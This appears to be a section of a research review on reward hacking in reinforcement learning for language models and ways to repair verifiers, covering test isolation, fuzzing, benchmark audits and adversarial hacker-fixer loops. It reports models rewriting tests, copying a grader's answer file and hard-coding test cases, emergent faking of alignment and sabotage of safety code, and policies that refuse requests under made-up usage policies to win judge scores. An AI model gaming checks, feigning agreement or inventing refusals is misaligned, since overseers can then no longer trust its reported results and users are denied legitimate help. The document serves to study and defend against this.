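In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which links reward hacking to other misconduct. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to feign agreement with their developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. Khalifa and colleagues' own experiments support only a narrower claim, because they tested whether hacking spread to other programming tasks and did not look for deliberate deception or sabotage.

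Tampering also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. Khalifa and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, a benchmark on which any pass is direct evidence of hacking. Frontier models cheated on up to 76% of its realistic tasks. If passes were counted as successes, the model that cheated most would rank first. Cheating rates also differ greatly between models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 frontier models using software tools, in which models exploited the grading script on 0% to 22.3% of tasks.

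Phi-4-mini illustrates the measurement problem. After training with editable tests, it hacked 99.9% of the LeetCode test problems when it could still edit the tests, but solved 1.2% when it could not.

### What isolating the verifier restores

The direct remedy is to keep the verifier where the policy cannot reach it. For example, when the policy submits a program, the program is run against a copy of the original tests that the policy has no permission to change. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this amounts to observing the reward from a safe state.

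Wu and Tang trained the same models with and without permission to rewrite the tests, so their results show what isolating the tests preserves. The hacking rate in the table comes from LeetCode problems on which every model could edit the tests. The other columns give the share of problems solved when no model could edit them.

| Model | Tests during training | Hacking rate | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
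|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Editable | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Isolated | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Editable | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Isolated | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

The models trained with editable tests did worse on all three benchmarks, even though they could not tamper with the tests during those evaluations. Isolating the tests only after training would therefore be too late. The table has no scores from before training, so it does not show how much the models learned from training with isolated tests.

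Isolation also worked better than penalising the hacks. Wu and Tang compared the models' internal activations on sentences that described taking a shortcut with those on matched sentences that did not. They used the difference to score how strongly a response resembled shortcut-taking, and lowered the reward for high-scoring responses. The most effective version cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate to 24.9% and raised its LeetCode result to 12.0%, but the isolated run did better on both measures. They acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler, but they gave the models access to make hacking easy to observe.

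Making the test file read-only is not always enough. In Countdown-Code, the model that changed the target did so in the file where it had to write its answer. The verifier also needs its own copy of the original numbers and target. With both protections, a pass in that game would mean the policy had solved the problem, and the ground-truth reading would be correct.

For most tasks, isolation restores only part of that reading. The score again comes from running the designers' check on the policy's output, as was assumed for the sorting function. But protecting the tests does not make them more complete, so tests without negative numbers still accept the faulty list program. Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether policies that cannot reach the tests would find other ways to hack. The train puzzles show that some would, because policies there hacked a verifier they could not reach.

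Complete isolation may also be impossible when the task is to change the agent's environment. To check whether an agent has repaired a server, for example, the verifier has to inspect the server, and the agent may have changed the logs and settings the check relies on. Gupta and Joshi review audits showing that models can exploit graders in such tasks, but they found no study that trains a policy on agentic tasks and measures how verifier errors affect it.

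## How verifiers themselves get corrected

Isolating the tests protects them from the policy, but any mistakes remain until somebody revises the tests. The verifier's rules stay the same however many of the policy's wrong answers they accept. A frozen reward model has the same weakness, though its developers can retrain it on new labels. Repairing a verifier differs from retraining a reward model in what triggers it, what information and resources it requires, and how late it comes.

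Developers who retrain a reward model usually do so on a schedule, as Google DeepMind did, whether or not anyone suspects an error. This requires new human judgments of the current policy's responses, and new labels can correct a mistake after about one round. Developers can correct a rule-based verifier only after someone suspects a flaw, finds it and works out the right verdict. That repair is more exact, though, because a new rule that treats "0.5" as "1/2" applies to every later response, while a refitted reward model has to generalise from a sample of judgments.

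### Drawing new tests for each attempt

For programs, developers can automate part of the revision by generating fresh tests. Suppose a program gives the wrong output on 5% of the inputs that a random test generator produces. Its chances of passing ten tests and fifty tests are

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

If the developers draw ten tests once and keep them, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten exposes the bug. If none does, the program earns the full reward on every attempt throughout training. Fifty fixed tests make this much less likely, but if they all miss the bug, the program still earns the full reward every time.

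If the verifier draws ten new tests for each attempt, the faulty program passes about 60% of the time, while a correct program always passes. Suppose a group of sixteen responses contains eight correct programs and eight copies of the faulty one, five of which happen to pass. GRPO gives each of the thirteen passing responses an advantage of +0.48 and each of the three failures −2.08. The faulty program averages −0.48, so the update makes it less likely. With a fixed suite that missed the bug, all sixteen would pass and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Redrawing the tests therefore lets the policy correct itself as the gambler does, because trying the faulty program now produces evidence against it. Egashira and colleagues found something similar: the policy did not exploit their trigger words when the words worked only half the time.

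Drawing fresh tests does little to correct for rare bugs. A program that fails on one input in a thousand still passes ten fresh tests 99% of the time, so its average reward is almost the same as a correct program's. Fresh tests also require a trusted way to compute the right output for each new input, usually a reference solution. If the reference is wrong, the tests will penalise correct programs.

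Redrawing tests cannot add a requirement that the generator never samples. The 5% in the example is a share of the generator's inputs, not of the inputs users will supply. If the generator for the list problem produces only positive numbers, the program that starts its running maximum at 0 will pass every test. Someone has to notice the missing negative numbers and change the generator.

The training runs by Zhang compared two fixed test suites, so they do not show what redrawing would have done.

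### Searching for flaws before training

Fuzzing means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see which ones it mishandles. Ray applies it to verifiers before training begins. The method takes tasks with known answers and generates wrong responses in several styles, such as one that mentions the right number and then concludes with another. It scores each response with the verifier under test and a stricter one. Any response that only the first accepts is a possible exploit.

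Ray tried this on verifiers with planted bugs. The flawed mathematics verifier accepted the first number anywhere in a response and passed 83% of wrong answers. The flawed code verifier accepted printed text as proof that a program worked and passed 56%. As with Ray's tool-call verifier, adding checks one at a time showed which repair mattered most. Requiring a marked final answer cut the mathematics verifier's false positives from 100 in 120 to 28, and reading numbers more strictly removed the rest.

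A simple search that kept and varied high-scoring response templates ended with an average reward of 0.967 from the flawed mathematics verifier, while only 15% of the responses passed the strict one. In random trials on mathematics, two scores from the flawed verifier were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials, and four were enough in all 100. The pool of templates was small and contained many exploits by design, so a real policy would probably need more scores to find one.

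The experiments ran on a computer without a graphics processor, so this kind of revision takes little compute and can happen before training starts. However, it relies on the stricter verifier, and comparing the two verifiers won't reveal a flaw they share. Ray also warns that a false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases.

Zhang's audit starts from responses that a model actually wrote. Problems where more of the untrained model's programs were false positives tended to be those where more false positives were rewarded during training (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the false positives. An audit like this finds tricks the policy already uses, while fuzzing can include tricks it has not yet learned, if the fuzzer's author thinks of them.

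### Flaws that surfaced after release

Many verifiers reach users before anyone examines them this closely. In SWE-bench and its successors, an agent receives a bug report from an open-source project and writes a patch (a change to the code). The agent passes if the patch satisfies hidden tests. Developers use these tasks mainly to compare models, but they build training tasks the same way.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a corrected version of SWE-bench, in August 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review. OpenAI did this review because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

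At least six engineers examined each of 138 benchmark tasks that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, roughly a sixth of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One test suite imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct patch that used another name failed immediately. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.

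These are false negatives, which was likely because the tasks were chosen from models' failures. Models tend to pass tasks whose tests accept too much, so those tasks would rarely appear in such a sample.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with investigator agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

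This time, some tests enforced unstated details, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. This gap suggests that agents are worse at noticing what a test suite fails to check, although the engineers were generally more willing to call a task broken.

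The more direct evidence about training concerns SWE-Gym, a set of tasks made for that purpose. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), language models from two companies audited 2,265 of its tasks. A task's tests counted as faulty only if a model wrote a patch that followed the task description but failed the tests. By this standard, 1,091 tasks (48%) had faulty tests, and both families of models agreed on 963 of them.

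The repair added the missing requirement to the task description instead of changing the tests. The new description had to avoid giving away the solution, and the repaired task had to pass the audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

### Attacking a test suite and repairing it

While OpenAI began with tasks that models failed, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched SWE-bench Verified for tests that accept wrong patches. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and part of the reference fix (the project developers' own patch), and asked it for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the patches and compared each passing one with the reference fix, first line by line and then by their behavior on a set of inputs.

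| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures cover 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's twelve projects. A patch that behaves differently may still be a valid alternative, so the last column is the safer measure of wrong patches. One clearly wrong patch set certain security variables only for the exact file names used in the tests. The jump from the first row to the second means that a suite's false positive rate depends on the policy attacking it, so a suite that looks sound today may fail against a stronger policy.

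Gupta and Joshi give a higher figure for the weaker attacker, 28.5%, which matches the first version of Rajan's paper. In that version, Rajan counted 14 vulnerable tasks without comparing the patches with the reference. On three of them, the only passing patches turned out to be the correct fix.

The first version's repairs were less successful. A model wrote new tests to block each wrong patch, and a second model judged whether they worked. Rajan originally reported 9 of 11 flawed tasks as repaired, and the review repeats that figure. The judge had counted 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan later ran the tests, only 1 was. Of the new tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% failed on the reference fix, so adding them would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

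The current procedure keeps a new test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Rajan applied this to the examples that had trained a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B, which were included because their patches passed the original tests. Rajan found 324 wrong fixes and produced working tests for 290. The new tests came too late for that model, but they can reject the same wrong fixes when another model is trained on those tasks. An audit of 400 rewarded attempts from another training set cost $2.51 and found nine wrong fixes. Language models made all the final judgments about which fixes were wrong, and no person checked them.

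People can revise a suite with more authority, but it takes them much more work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes repairing the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Engineers ruled on the tasks that audits had flagged, and the team repaired or removed 480 of them. Rajan puts the work at 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per affected task. Rajan then attacked 100 of the repaired benchmark's 642 tasks and found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. One of these patches replaced a program for rewriting queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

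These attacks show what a suite permits, not what models usually submit. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks, but only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models were clearly wrong. The count of 12 is a lower bound, and a separate audit that Rajan cites, which used a different standard, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined. Training also puts more pressure on a weak suite than a single evaluation does.

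### Repeating the attack after each repair

A single audit corrects a verifier once, whereas repeated retraining corrects a reward model many times. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a way to correct a verifier repeatedly. One agent looks for ways to pass without doing the task, a second patches the verifier, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass, after which the cycle repeats. Like repeated retraining, the loop responds to current behaviour, but that behaviour comes from an agent assigned to attack the verifier, not from the policy in training.

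On KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, the loop cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, whose tasks use the command line, it cut the rate only from 50% to 39%. Defences built against a weaker model's attacks also reduced the success rate of a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal Bench. The loop probably did better on KernelBench because its tasks are less varied. A defence that works on one KernelBench task may work on most of them, while each Terminal Bench task has its own verifier.

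Repairs to the surroundings of a task can work as well as repairs to its tests. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with files and software tools. In one case, a model had to search a large log for certain records, found a file with the grader's precomputed answers, and copied them. Thaman then made four changes:

- The grader used randomised intermediate outputs, so a model could not guess them.
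- It checked each step of the work separately.
- It required strict formats, treated unreadable output as a failure and protected its own files.
- The models could read fewer files.

Together, these changes cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved hardly moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models could evidently solve most tasks without exploits. The third change had the largest effect on its own. Thaman tested models that were already trained, so the result does not show what a policy would learn over thousands of attempts against the hardened graders. Exploits were also more common on harder versions of the tasks, and Thaman expects hardening to bring smaller returns as models find subtler exploits.

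### Putting a stronger verifier behind a weak one

Developers can keep a rule-based verifier and add a model that catches its mistakes. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks an answer only after the rules have rejected it. They had found that the rules wrongly rejected about 20% of all responses during training. Early in training, the rules accepted no response for half of the problems, so GRPO got no signal from those problems, although only 35% of the problems had no correct response.

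The largest improvement, up to 10%, came on a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to check. Gupta and Joshi put the gain in average accuracy at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking 6% longer. They note that Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, though it rarely did so in Cai and colleagues' test.

Other stronger verifiers have produced similarly small gains. According to Gupta and Joshi, xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than the math-verify library, but using it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. This fits the finding that an answer checker's false negatives mostly slow learning, so removing them helps only a little.

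There is more to repair in learned judges, and developers can retrain them much as they retrain reward models. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that fooled a judge, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, average false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs that had collapsed did so again. But a second search found new strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The fine-tuning covered the exploits in its training data, and a further round of repair would require a new search.

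Each of these revisions needs a standard better than the verifier being repaired, and that standard can fail too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. They fine-tuned smaller judges on its scores, some that gave a score immediately and others that wrote out their reasoning first, and then trained policies against these judges. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge agreed with the reference about equally well on a fixed set of responses.

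Policies trained on judges that scored without reasoning first showed the pattern Gao and colleagues had found, in which the training score rose while the reference score fell. Policies trained on reasoning judges also earned high scores from the reference judge, even when the reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters and the non-reasoning judge had 14 billion. The reasoning judges needed as many GPUs as the policy itself.

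The policies had earned their high scores not by answering better but by learning to refuse requests for breaking a usage policy they had made up, then adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The reference judge accepted this, even though Liu and colleagues had already included instructions against manipulative answers in its prompt. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

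A developer who relied on the reference judge to decide when to revise the training judge would have seen no reason to do so. Liu and colleagues discovered the strategy by reading the policies' outputs.
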